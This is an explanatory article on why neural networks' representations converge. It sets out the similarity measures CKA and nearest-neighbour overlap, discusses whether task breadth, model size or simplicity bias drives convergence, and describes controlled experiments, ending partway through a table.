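# How to test whether task breadth, model size or inductive bias makes neural networks' representations converge

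## The three proposed causes and the evidence they were meant to explain

Neural networks that learn separately, from different random starting weights and often from different data, tend to represent the same inputs in similar ways. Lenc and Vedaldi found early evidence of this in 2015, when they joined the first layers of one trained image classifier to the last layers of another with only a simple learned map in between, and the hybrid still performed well. One network had learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, and the other from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Drawing on this and many similar results, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical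 model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Similarly, a photograph and its caption each give partial information about the same scene, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data should recover something of the scene itself.

The claim is that representations are becoming more alike and, more ambitiously, that they are approaching a model of the world behind the data. Huh and colleagues derive this model for an idealized world, where a certain family of learners arrives at similarities equal, up to a constant, to pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. The dispute over causes concerns why representations are becoming more alike. Huh and colleagues offer three possible reasons: training on more tasks, greater model size, and a bias in training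 toward simple solutions.

### Kernels and two ways to compare them

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a network assigns to an input. In a layer with 512 units, every photograph becomes a list of 512 numbers. There is no point in comparing two networks' lists entry by entry, because unit 17 in one has no particular relation to unit 17 in the other, and the lists may differ in length. The relations among inputs are a better basis. If $f(x)$ is the representation of input $x$, the kernel is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs,

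$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. For $n$ inputs this is an $n \times n$ table, however many units the layer has. On their project page Huh and colleagues give the example of fruit: if a text network and an image network agree, then the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the first should be close to the similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange in the second. Representational similarity is how far two such tables agree. Many papers call it "alignment", a word with another meaning in AI safety.

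The most common score for whole kernels is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a tool for comparing neural networks. For two kernels $K$ and $L$ over the same $n$ inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^{2}}}, \qquad \tilde K = HKH, \quad \tilde L = HLH.$$

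Here $H = I_n - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, so $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two tables after centring. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and dividing by the square roots removes the overall scale. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the centred tables differ only by a positive factor. With inner-product kernels, CKA simplifies to $\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2 / (\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F)$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and every column centred, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

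Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that was sensitive to such stretching because they proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation would give the same answer for any two representations with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the activations have full rank. Such a score would be useless for studying the effect of model size in networks that wide, which are the ones of interest.

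The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues use for their main results, looks only at close relations. For each input, take its $k$ nearest neighbours in one network and its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other, count the overlap, divide by $k$, and average over inputs:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(x_i)\cap S_g(x_i)|}{k},$$

where $S_f(x_i)$ and $S_g(x_i)$ are the two neighbour sets. Suppose there are six photographs, of a cat, a dog, a wolf, a car, a lorry and a tractor, and $k = 2$. In network A each animal has the other two animals as its neighbours, and each vehicle the other two vehicles. Network B is the same except that the cat and the car lie close together, perhaps because both turn up in front of houses: the cat's neighbours are the dog and the car, and the car's are the cat and the lorry. Four photographs then have both neighbours in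 common across the two networks and score 1. The cat and the car have one of two in common and score 0.5. The average is $5/6$, or about 0.83.

That number has to be compared with the score that unrelated representations get by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this averages $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of inputs. It is 0.4 for two neighbours and six photographs, but only about 0.01 for ten neighbours and a thousand inputs. The paper also shows that greater width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores.

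Huh and colleagues tried CKA early on and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. CKA gives weight to every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones (their example is an orange and Bill Gates), and they judged this stricter than their purpose required. When they restricted a hybrid of CKA and neighbour overlap to fewer and fewer neighbours, the trend became clearer. Focusing on near neighbours is defensible, but it limits what the evidence can support. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker criteria. They regard convergence of whole kernels as an open question.

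### The two observations

Huh and colleagues' first comparison covers 78 vision models. They measured the quality of each model's representation with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of 19 image-classification tasks that range from natural photographs to specialized and structured images. For each task they trained a linear classifier on the frozen representation, and they counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then sorted the models into bins by transfer performance and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score between models within each bin, with $k = 10$ and 1,000 images from the Places-365 validation set. Representations were more similar to one another in the stronger bins than in the weaker ones.

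The second comparison crosses modalities and is more surprising, because a language model trained on text alone has never received an image. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, then gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. This produced two kernels over the same items, and they scored the overlap of neighbours with $k = 10$. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models.

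The agreement is modest. The score reaches 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the two networks share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. That is still well above the chance level of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The comparison with chance slightly overstates the agreement, because Huh and colleagues report the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of large differences still to explain.

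The captions probably account for some of the gap. In a further test, Huh and colleagues had a language model summarize very detailed image descriptions to various lengths, then compared the representations again. Longer captions gave higher similarity. Only the text had changed, so such a score depends on how much information the paired inputs share as well as on the networks.

### Three places in the training objective

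To explain the trend, Huh and colleagues start from the way machine learning usually works. Training looks for the function

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f,x)\big] + \mathcal{R}(f).$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the function class, the set of functions that an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures error on the task, so the middle term is the average loss. $\mathcal{R}$ is a regularization term, such as a penalty on large weights. Each explanation concerns a different part of the formula.

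The Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which concerns $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{L}$, is that fewer representations are competent for $N$ tasks than for some smaller number, so models that learn more tasks have fewer solutions open to them. Let $S_t$ be the set of networks of a given architecture that solve task $t$ to some standard. A network that solves all $N$ tasks lies in the solution set $S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N$, and adding a task can shrink this set or leave it unchanged but cannot enlarge it. This part of the argument is nearly true by definition. The hypothesis also assumes that fewer solutions means more similar ones, which needs empirical evidence because a small set can still contain very different solutions. Huh and colleagues treat each additional data point as a constraint in the same sense as each additional task, so on their wording, a network that learns one task from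 ten times as many examples is also under more pressure to converge.

The Capacity Hypothesis is that if an optimal representation exists, a larger function class $\mathcal{F}$ is more likely to contain it, or something near it. Two small models whose function classes miss the optimum will learn different representations, while two large ones can both reach it, so bigger models should be more likely to share a representation. This prediction assumes that the optimum is more or less unique and that the optimizer finds it. If many different representations are equally good, a larger function class contains more of them, and similarity might well fall with size.

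The Simplicity Bias Hypothesis addresses that gap. It concerns both $\mathcal{R}$ and preferences that are not in the formula. Many functions may fit the training data equally well, and even without an added penalty, the optimizer, initial weights and architecture determine which of them training reaches. Such a preference is usually called implicit regularization. Huh and colleagues hold that deep networks are biased toward simple fits to the data and that this bias is stronger in bigger models, so bigger models should end up in a smaller region of the possible solutions.

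The Capacity Hypothesis and the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis are hard to test separately because both involve model size. Size is the proposed cause in the first, and in the second it determines, by definition, the strength of the bias. Both therefore predict that widening a network will make representations more similar, so observing that increase doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the bias while keeping the width fixed, or widen the network without strengthening the bias.

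### Why the observations cannot choose between the causes

Both of the 2024 observations fit all three explanations. Strong models have usually had more varied training and are usually larger, and if the bias toward simplicity grows with size, they also have a stronger bias. The details of the comparisons make the explanations even harder to tell apart.

Huh and colleagues sorted the vision models by how many VTAB tasks each could solve. They applied VTAB after training, so it measures competence, meaning how useful a finished representation is for new tasks, rather than how many tasks a model was trained on. A network trained with one objective on a good collection of photographs may solve most of the benchmark. The figure therefore relates similarity to competence, which none of the three hypotheses is about as such.

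Of the 78 models, 17 are vision transformers, from tiny to giant, trained by methods that include classification, reconstruction of masked images, a self-supervised method called DINO, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The other 61 are ResNets, an older convolutional design. Sixty of these were trained on images alone by contrastive methods, which pull together the representations of altered copies of one image and push apart those of different images. The last one is untrained, with random weights. In Huh and colleagues' list, no training method occurs with both designs, so comparing training objectives while adjusting for architecture would require guessing about models missing from the set.

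Some subsets of the models come closer to a fair comparison. Forty-nine are ResNet-18s of the same size, trained with the same type of loss on different images, so size cannot explain any difference in similarity among them. But their training sets range from photographs to synthetic images, so realism, variety and the resulting competence all change together, and none of these networks was trained on more tasks than another. In the vision-language comparison, CLIP models' representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, as expected given that CLIP trains on captions. This similarity fell after fine-tuning for ImageNet classification. Since fine-tuning left architecture and size unchanged, the result suggests that training caused the drop. It cannot isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because fine-tuning also replaced the language supervision.

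The same difficulty is easier to see in the language models. Within one family, larger models also predict text better, so a plot of similarity against performance would look much the same as a plot of similarity against size. Huh and colleagues also found that language models whose representations are more similar to a strong vision model's do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. They read this as support for the idea that convergence leads toward a more accurate model of the world. The same result would appear if competence rose for other reasons and increased similarity, or if scale increased both. Whether competence is a cause, an intermediate step or a by-product is a separate problem. More surveys of this kind would not help much as long as developers also give their larger models more data, broader training and better methods.

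### What a controlled experiment has to compare

To isolate the effect of one factor, an experimenter trains networks from scratch, changes that factor while keeping the rest the same, and measures how similar the separately trained networks' representations are. Training from scratch matters because two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint will be similar partly due to their shared origin. Each setting needs several random seeds, since a single pair could be similar or different by chance. The inputs, layer and similarity score must also stay the same throughout.

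Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, uses such a set-up. The "world" consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Seven geometric tasks produce the training data, such as finding the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments with cities at their ends cross. The networks are small Transformers that receive only code names for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates. Park can therefore add or remove a task without changing the world or the architecture, which nobody can do with the models in a survey. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach with permutations instead of cities. It keeps the notation fixed, varies the set of training tasks, and uses CKA to measure how similar the resulting networks are.

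Experiments like these can compare two kinds of network pair. In a same-task pair, both networks learn the same tasks and differ only in their random seed. In a disjoint pair, the networks have no training task in common; for example, one might learn distance and triangle area while the other learns angle and perimeter. High similarity in a same-task pair means that the tasks, together with the architecture and the biases of training, allow little variation in the representations. High similarity in a disjoint pair has to come from something the networks share other than a task, such as the world behind both sets of tasks, the format of the inputs, or the architecture.

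The set argument for task breadth applies directly only to same-task pairs, where both networks come from one solution set that shrinks as tasks are added. Networks in a disjoint pair come from two different solution sets. Each set shrinks as its own list of tasks grows, but this doesn't imply that the two sets become more alike. To predict that they do, one has to assume that the tasks depend on the same underlying facts, and that a network does best on many of them by representing those facts in much the same way. This assumption is the specifically Platonic part of the hypothesis, and disjoint pairs are the ones that test it. They are also closer than same-task pairs to the comparison between vision and language models, which share neither a task nor a type of input.

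If an experimenter draws larger task sets from a fixed pool without keeping them disjoint, the sets overlap more, and the networks' representations may become more similar simply because the networks share more tasks. With seven tasks in the pool, two networks can have at most three each without sharing any.

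## The case for task breadth, and tests that add tasks without adding data

The idea behind the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis is that more tasks leave fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues credit it to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who named it the contravariance principle. Under this principle, a challenging goal has fewer solutions than an easy one. Cao and Yamins proposed it for the study of the brain. Countless mechanisms could tell light from dark, but far fewer could recognize objects as well as a person does, so an artificial network that reaches that level is more likely to resemble the brain.

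The principle is about the difficulty of tasks, but Huh and colleagues apply it to their number. Ten easy tasks that all depend on one feature of the input may constrain a network less than a single hard task that depends on every feature. The case for breadth therefore depends on what the added tasks require a network to represent. It also needs to explain why two networks with no task in common should end up alike, which the set argument does not do.

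### A theorem about tasks that span the world

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) provides such a reason for a simple kind of world. Its state is a vector $x^*$ of $D$ numbers, which the network never receives directly. At each time step, the network gets an observation $f(x^* + \text{noise})$, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $f$ can be any function that gives different outputs for different inputs. Each of $N$ tasks is a yes-or-no question about which side of a flat boundary the state lies on. The answer to task $i$ is yes if $c_i^{\mathsf T}x^* > b_i$, where the vector $c_i$ sets the boundary's orientation and $b_i$ its position. The network has to answer all the questions at once from a single internal state, giving a probability for each.

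The theorem assumes that these probabilities are correct given the observations, that there is some noise, and that the vectors $c_i$ span all $D$ dimensions, which requires at least $D$ tasks. Under these assumptions, the internal state must encode $\mu$, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $x^*$.

The proof turns probabilities back into distances. After $t$ observations, the remaining uncertainty about $x^*$ is a Gaussian spread of width $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ around $\mu$. If each $c_i$ has length 1, the correct probability of a yes is therefore

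$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\,\big(c_i^{\mathsf T}\mu - b_i\big)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c_i^{\mathsf T}\mu - b_i$ is the signed distance from $\mu$ to the boundary. A probability near 0.5 means that $\mu$ is close to the boundary, and one near 1 means that it lies well over on the yes side. Since $\Phi$ has an inverse, the $N$ probabilities give $N$ distances. With $C$ as the matrix whose rows are the $c_i$, solving for $\mu$ gives

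$$\mu = (C^{\mathsf T}C)^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y) + b\right).$$

In a plane, the distances from two crossing lines fix a point, but the distances from any number of parallel lines don't, and $C^{\mathsf T}C$ then has no inverse. The method also fails without noise, because the correct answers are then zeros and ones, which carry no information about distance.

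Vafidis and colleagues relate their result to the Platonic hypothesis, suggesting that representations converge when tasks are diverse and comprehensive, meaning that they jointly span the variables behind the data. Two learners that perform entirely different tasks would both have to encode $\mu$, as long as each learner's tasks span the same $x^*$. The theorem makes no assumption about architecture or how the network became competent, so it would also cover a network that became competent without labels.

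The most demanding assumption is that the network's answers are optimal. Vafidis and colleagues relax it for networks whose errors are independent across tasks and average to zero. The error in the encoded estimate then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so more tasks would help even after the tasks span the world. They also extend the result to other kinds of noise, and to curved boundaries if the curves are gentle compared with the noise. If the output function has the usual S shape, $\mu$ is approximately a linear function of the internal state. But a state that contains a linear copy of $\mu$ can also contain other things, so the kernel can still vary considerably when the network's answers are fixed.

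They tested the theory on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and on GPT-2-type transformers, with five networks per setting. After training, they froze each network, fitted a linear decoder for $x^*$ on three quadrants of a two-variable world, and tested it on the fourth. Recurrent networks reached a median $R^2$ of 0.96 in the fourth quadrant, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four. With more variables, decoding was poor when the number of tasks $N$ was smaller than the number of variables $D$, and improved once $N$ reached $D$. The improvement was gradual in recurrent networks when $D$ was large, while decoding from the transformers was almost perfect as soon as $N$ reached $D$. Extra noise during training could substitute for extra tasks. With more noise, three tasks gave about the same result as twelve, so an experiment on task count also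 has to hold the noise constant.

Huh and colleagues expect limits on energy and compute to work against convergence, since a system with one narrow purpose can save resources with shortcuts that need no accurate model of the world. The work of Vafidis and colleagues gives a reason to expect the opposite for a system with many tasks. The size of their shared representation grows linearly with the number of variables, whereas they calculate that models which execute one task at a time grow linearly with the number of tasks and exponentially with the number of variables. A tight budget would then favour the shared representation. Both expectations could be right, if scarcity makes representations diverge among narrow systems but converge among broad ones. A test would have to penalize activity or size and vary the number of tasks under that penalty.

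### What breadth predicts and its rivals do not

The theorem is about what one network encodes, and similarity is a relation between two, but an idealized case connects them. Suppose a layer holds nothing except each input's signed distance from each task's boundary, and the inputs vary equally in every direction. If the boundary vectors of networks A and B form the rows of $C_A$ and $C_B$, the formula for CKA reduces to

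$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M_A M_B)}{\|M_A\|_F\,\|M_B\|_F}, \qquad M = C^{\mathsf T}C.$$

In a plane, with one task per network, CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between the two networks' boundary vectors, which averages 0.5 for random directions. With two random tasks per network the average is about 0.70, and with ten it is about 0.91. If each network has two boundaries that meet at right angles, CKA is exactly 1, even if the networks have no boundary in common.

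If a network has one task and gains a redundant one with a parallel boundary, $M$ doubles but CKA does not change. When the tasks already span the plane, adding a duplicate can lower CKA because it gives one direction extra weight.

If breadth is the cause, similarity should rise with the number of independent tasks when width, data and regularization are fixed, even for disjoint pairs. Redundant tasks should add little or nothing, and the rise should stop or slow greatly once the tasks cover the world's variables. Neither rival predicts this pattern. The Capacity Hypothesis doesn't because changing only the tasks leaves the function class the same, and the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis doesn't because it attributes convergence to a preference that the experiment leaves unchanged. An experimenter has to check performance on every task, since wide networks can retain rare tasks that narrow ones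 drop, and a task a network hasn't learned may not constrain it.

### The city experiment

Park's experiment tests the central prediction, that similarity rises even between networks with disjoint tasks. Its world has two variables per city, the longitude and latitude on a flat map. Each city's code name contains a random number, so the name gives no clue to the location. The seven tasks are:

- the distance between two cities
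- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another, out of eight
- the perimeter of a polygon of cities
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others
- whether two line segments cross

The network is a transformer with six layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 128. It learns to predict each question and its answer one character at a time. For most comparisons, Park takes each city's representation from the fifth layer.

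Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. Distance produced long threads, angle a flat sheet, and compass direction separate clusters. Yet a linear decoder could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every single-task network except the one trained on crossing. Again excluding crossing, CKA between networks trained on different single tasks fell as low as 0.48.

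Park then trained networks on seven of the possible two-task combinations, with three seeds each. CKA between different combinations was always above 0.84. Some of those combinations share a task, so the relevant comparison is between disjoint pairs, which have no task in common. For these, the average CKA in layers 4 to 6 rose sharply from one task to two and levelled off near 0.85 at two to three tasks, while CKA in layer 3 kept rising. The pattern was the same for all three seeds. In a fuller comparison with only one seed, Park used all 21 two-task and all 35 three-task combinations, which give 105 and 70 disjoint pairs.

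Those counts overstate the evidence. The 105 pairs come from 21 networks, so one odd network affects ten of them. The levelling-off rests on two points, and the pool of seven tasks is too small to give a third. It probably reflects a ceiling, because networks trained on the same two tasks with different seeds can score as low as 0.89, which leaves disjoint pairs little room above 0.85.

The mix of tasks doesn't explain the rise in similarity. Distance produces the most unusual representations, yet it appears in a larger share of the comparisons as similarity increases. It is in 5 of the 15 possible pairs of the six tasks that can be learned alone, 60 of the 105 disjoint pairs at two tasks, and 60 of the 70 at three. If the networks in the one-seed comparison began with the same initial weights, that wouldn't matter much either, since it would be equally true for networks with one, two and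 three tasks.

Crossing was an accidental control. A network trained on crossing alone never learned it. Its accuracy stayed near chance, and the coordinates never became decodable, though Park thinks it probably did learn the format of the answers. Its CKA with the other networks was close to zero even though it had the same architecture, city names and style of question, so those shared features can't be enough to make networks alike. When Park paired crossing with any other task, the network learned both. Park guesses that the other task provides the coordinates that crossing needs. If so, extra tasks can also help training find a solution at all, which the set argument leaves out. This can't explain the main result, however, because the other six tasks all trained well alone and Park leaves crossing out of the one-task average.

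The result fits the prediction about disjoint tasks, but it is hard to explain if what matters is that the tasks span the world's variables. One task was already enough for a network to encode both coordinates, so adding a second can't have helped by covering a missing variable. The distances between all pairs of cities also determine their positions up to a shift, rotation or reflection of the map, and so determine every answer to the other tasks except compass direction. Judged by the facts it contains, distance is among the most comprehensive tasks in the pool, yet it produced the least typical representations. Park notes that the one-task representations differ a good deal outside the directions that the decoder uses, and the second task seems to have reduced those differences. Convergence may therefore depend on the variety of calculations that a network has to make with the coordinates,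 as well as on the coordinates themselves.

Park's fine-tuning experiments gave similar evidence. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it on one type of question about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After training on angle questions, the network could use the new cities in all the other tasks, but training on distance questions did not help with any other task. Training on distance together with another task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone, and the linear decoder then placed the new cities badly. A network with twice the hidden size had the same problem. So a representation that looks shared when the network answers questions may still contain task-specific parts that further training can act on.

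### Three meanings of "fixed data"

Park concludes that task diversity drives the convergence, and not just the quantity of data or the pressure to perform. Park controls for quantity by having every run process 42 million rows of text, where a row is one question with its answer. But each task has its own million unique rows, so a one-task network trains on one million rows 42 times, a two-task network on two million rows 21 times, and a three-task network on three million rows 14 times. Adding tasks therefore also adds unique data, and it reduces exposure to each task from 42 million rows to 21 million and then 14 million.

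It is hard to say how much this matters. A million distance questions mention each city about 400 times, far more than two unknown coordinates seem to require. Park also finds that representations settle in roughly the first 15 per cent of training, or about six passes through the data for a one-task network, so the dozens of later repetitions are probably not why one-task networks differ from one another. But by that point a two-task network has trained on twice as many different rows. Huh and colleagues argue that extra data also adds constraints, so one-task networks trained on two million unique rows might also be more similar to one another. That comparison is missing, as are three others that would each hold a different factor fixed.

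| Design | Held fixed | Left to vary as tasks increase |
|---|---|---|
| Park's runs | Rows processed (42 million); unique rows per task (1 million) | Total unique rows rise; exposure per task falls |
| Fixed total, split among tasks | Rows processed; total unique rows; number of repetitions | Unique rows and exposure per task both fall |
| Fixed inputs, more labels each | Rows processed; the groups of cities that the questions mention | Labels per group rise, and with them the unique rows; exposure per task falls |
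| Redundant relabelled tasks | What the network has to work out; row counts match those of a run with real tasks | Task names, answer formats and total unique rows |

So "fixed data" can mean the same number of rows processed, the same number of unique rows, or the same inputs. Park's runs fix only the number of rows processed.

Splitting a fixed total would give a one-task network a million distance questions, and a two-task network half a million distance questions and half a million angle questions. This design is biased against the hypothesis, because adding tasks leaves less data for each one. If similarity still rose with the number of tasks, more data could not be the reason. If similarity stayed flat, the result would be hard to interpret, because the networks might have learned each task less well. Measuring accuracy on each task would help to determine whether they had.

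An experimenter could fix the inputs by drawing one list of four-city groups and reusing it in every run. One network would learn only the area of the triangle formed by the first three cities in each group, and another would learn that area, an angle and whether two segments cross. The second network necessarily gets more information about each group, because a task that added none would not be new. But both networks see the same combinations of cities, so a wider sample of inputs could not explain an increase in similarity.

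The relabelled tasks serve as a control. Training a network on distance in kilometres and distance in miles, under two different names, would give it two tasks, two answer formats and two million unique rows, but nothing further to work out. If this raised similarity as much as training on distance and angle, breadth would not be the cause. A stricter test would pair distance with perimeter, which requires a further calculation but adds no new fact about the map, because a perimeter is a sum of distances. If kilometres and miles had no effect but distance and perimeter did, the cause would be the variety of calculations.

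### Same inputs, different labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) come close to the fixed-inputs design in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They tried to separate two things a pair of networks can share: training examples and tasks.

To test the effect of shared examples, they trained pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on the same classes and varied the proportion of photographs that the two had in common, with ten pairs per setting. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised CKA from 0.45 to 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.49 to 0.61 on TinyImageNet. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the increase was about 0.07. Image autoencoders stayed near 0.99 at every level of overlap, which left almost no room for an increase. Sharing examples therefore makes networks modestly more similar, but it can't explain Park's result, since the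 networks in a disjoint pair have no training rows in common.

Li and colleagues first varied how many classes the two networks shared. Networks that share a class also share its images, so this changes both the tasks and the data. From no overlap to full overlap, CKA fell by about 0.11 on CIFAR-100's own images, but on unfamiliar pictures it rose by 0.29 for handwritten digits and 0.24 for house numbers. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to a wider spread of features in networks with more overlap. That can't be the whole explanation, because CKA ignores a uniform change of scale.

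They then built a set of simple images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Every network trained on the same images, and only the labels differed. At the lowest level of task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. According to the fitted line, CKA rose by about 0.32 per level, from nearly zero to about 0.33 and then 0.65. On images from other collections, it rose by only 0.10 to 0.20 per level. Average accuracy was above 98 per cent on every set of labels, so differences in competence probably don't explain the rise.

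Identical images with different labels can therefore produce almost entirely different representations. Park's one-task networks, by contrast, learned from different rows of text and still reached at least 0.48. Park's distance and angle tasks depend on the same coordinates, whereas a shape gives no information about a digit. The experiments also differ in architecture and type of data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the assumption behind the prediction for disjoint pairs, that training on different tasks makes representations converge when the tasks depend on the same underlying facts.

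The experiment is less informative about breadth, because the number of attributes each network learned rose from one to three along with the overlap. The rise in CKA could come from learning more attributes, sharing more of them, or both. Training two networks on shape alone would help separate these explanations. If their CKA were already 0.65, sharing would be enough to explain the result. Varying breadth without overlap would require images with at least four attributes, so that each network could learn two that the other did not.

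Li and colleagues also compare the factors by mutual information, which here measures how closely CKA tracks the degree of overlap. Mutual information was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks on identical images, and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures can't be used to rank the causes, because they don't measure effect size and come from different datasets.

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) tests larger numbers of tasks. The data come from five variables with five categories each, or 25 categories in all. A random network with fixed weights scrambles these variables into 70 numbers, which are the input to the network under study. That network has to pass everything through a bottleneck of five groups of units, and in each group only the most active unit outputs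 1 while the rest output 0. A linear readout followed by an S-shaped function then predicts the answers to all the tasks from the bottleneck's output. Every input has a label for every task.

Gutheil and colleagues prove a counterpart to the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues. If the network solves its tasks perfectly and the tasks are varied enough to span the 25 categories, the bottleneck must contain the original variables, with at most the order of the variables and of their categories changed. Reordering units leaves inner products unchanged, so any two such networks would have identical kernels at the bottleneck and a CKA of 1, even with disjoint tasks. Gutheil and colleagues did not make that comparison. They checked whether each network had recovered the categories, using seven task counts with five seeds each:

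| Number of tasks | Networks that solved them perfectly (of 5) | Of those, networks that recovered the categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 at each count | none to check |
| 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 |

At first sight, this matches the threshold that the spanning account predicts, although it comes at 20 tasks instead of 25. The difference may arise because only 20 of the 25 entries can vary independently. Exactly one category of each variable is present at a time, so the entries for the first four categories determine the fifth.

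But the table doesn't isolate task count, because no network with 15 or fewer tasks solved them perfectly. Task count and success in training change together, much as they did for crossing in Park's experiment, so we can't tell from the table whether mastering ten tasks would leave the representation free to vary. The bottleneck also contributes to the result. When Gutheil and colleagues gave each group more units than its variable had categories, one of the five networks fell short of a perfect solution and mixed some of the variables together.

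## The case for model size, and tests that widen networks while tasks stay fixed

A network trained on 30 tasks may learn only 20 of them, and its width helps determine how many it learns. Size can therefore act partly through task breadth, instead of only competing with it as an explanation. Widening a network (adding units to its layers while keeping the number of layers fixed) changes at least four things that could make separately trained networks more alike. Each should produce a different curve of similarity against width, and the curves should level off at different points.

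### Four ways for width to act

The Capacity Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues concerns whether a network's function class contains the best representation for the training tasks. The class never shrinks as width grows, because a wide network can copy a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero. Once the class contains the best representation, widening the network further can't improve the best available solution, so similarity should rise up to that width and then level off. For more complex tasks, it should level off at a larger width.

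The coverage argument applies much more to networks of different designs or sizes than to networks that differ only in their random seeds, which are the kind most controlled experiments compare. Two networks with the same architecture and width have the same function class, and so the same best solution within it. If that solution is unique and both networks reach it, they will agree however narrow they are.

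Optimization is a separate mechanism, though Huh and colleagues mention it in the same sentence. A network may be able to represent a good solution and still fail to find it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Edelman and colleagues (2023) in which wider networks were more likely to start with some units already related to useful features. Narrow networks have fewer such units and may get stuck in different places depending on the seed. On this account, similarity rises with width while different seeds still end at different losses, and levels off once they all reach the same low loss. Longer training or a better optimizer should therefore let networks reach the same similarity at smaller widths, which the coverage explanation does not predict.

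The third mechanism is averaging. An entry in a layer's kernel, divided by the width $N$, is an average over units,

$$\frac{1}{N}K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i(x)\,h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$. If the units behave like independent draws from one distribution, this average settles down as $N$ grows, and its random part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Two seeds then have kernels that consist of a common part plus separate noise, and their similarity is roughly

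$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{1 + c/N},$$

where $c$ is the noise of a single unit relative to the common part. Suppose a task has ten uncorrelated features of equal strength, and each unit picks up one of them at random. Then $c$ is 9, and CKA is about 0.91 at width 90, 0.95 at width 180 and 0.99 at width 900. Once the width is large, the gap to 1 roughly halves with every doubling, and there is no particular width at which the curve bends.

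Averaging affects untrained networks too, so an experimenter should also measure similarity before training at each width. Averaging makes two networks agree only if they approach the same average. Networks trained on different tasks may each approach a different kernel, in which case the similarity of disjoint pairs would level off below 1.

Finally, wide networks may retain rare tasks that narrow ones drop. Similarity could then keep changing as width increases, until the networks are wide enough to learn every task. That width depends on how often the rarest task occurs in the training data, so changing the task frequencies should change it even if the tasks and the architecture stay the same.

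| Mechanism | Predicted curve | Where it levels off | What should move it |
|---|---|---|---|
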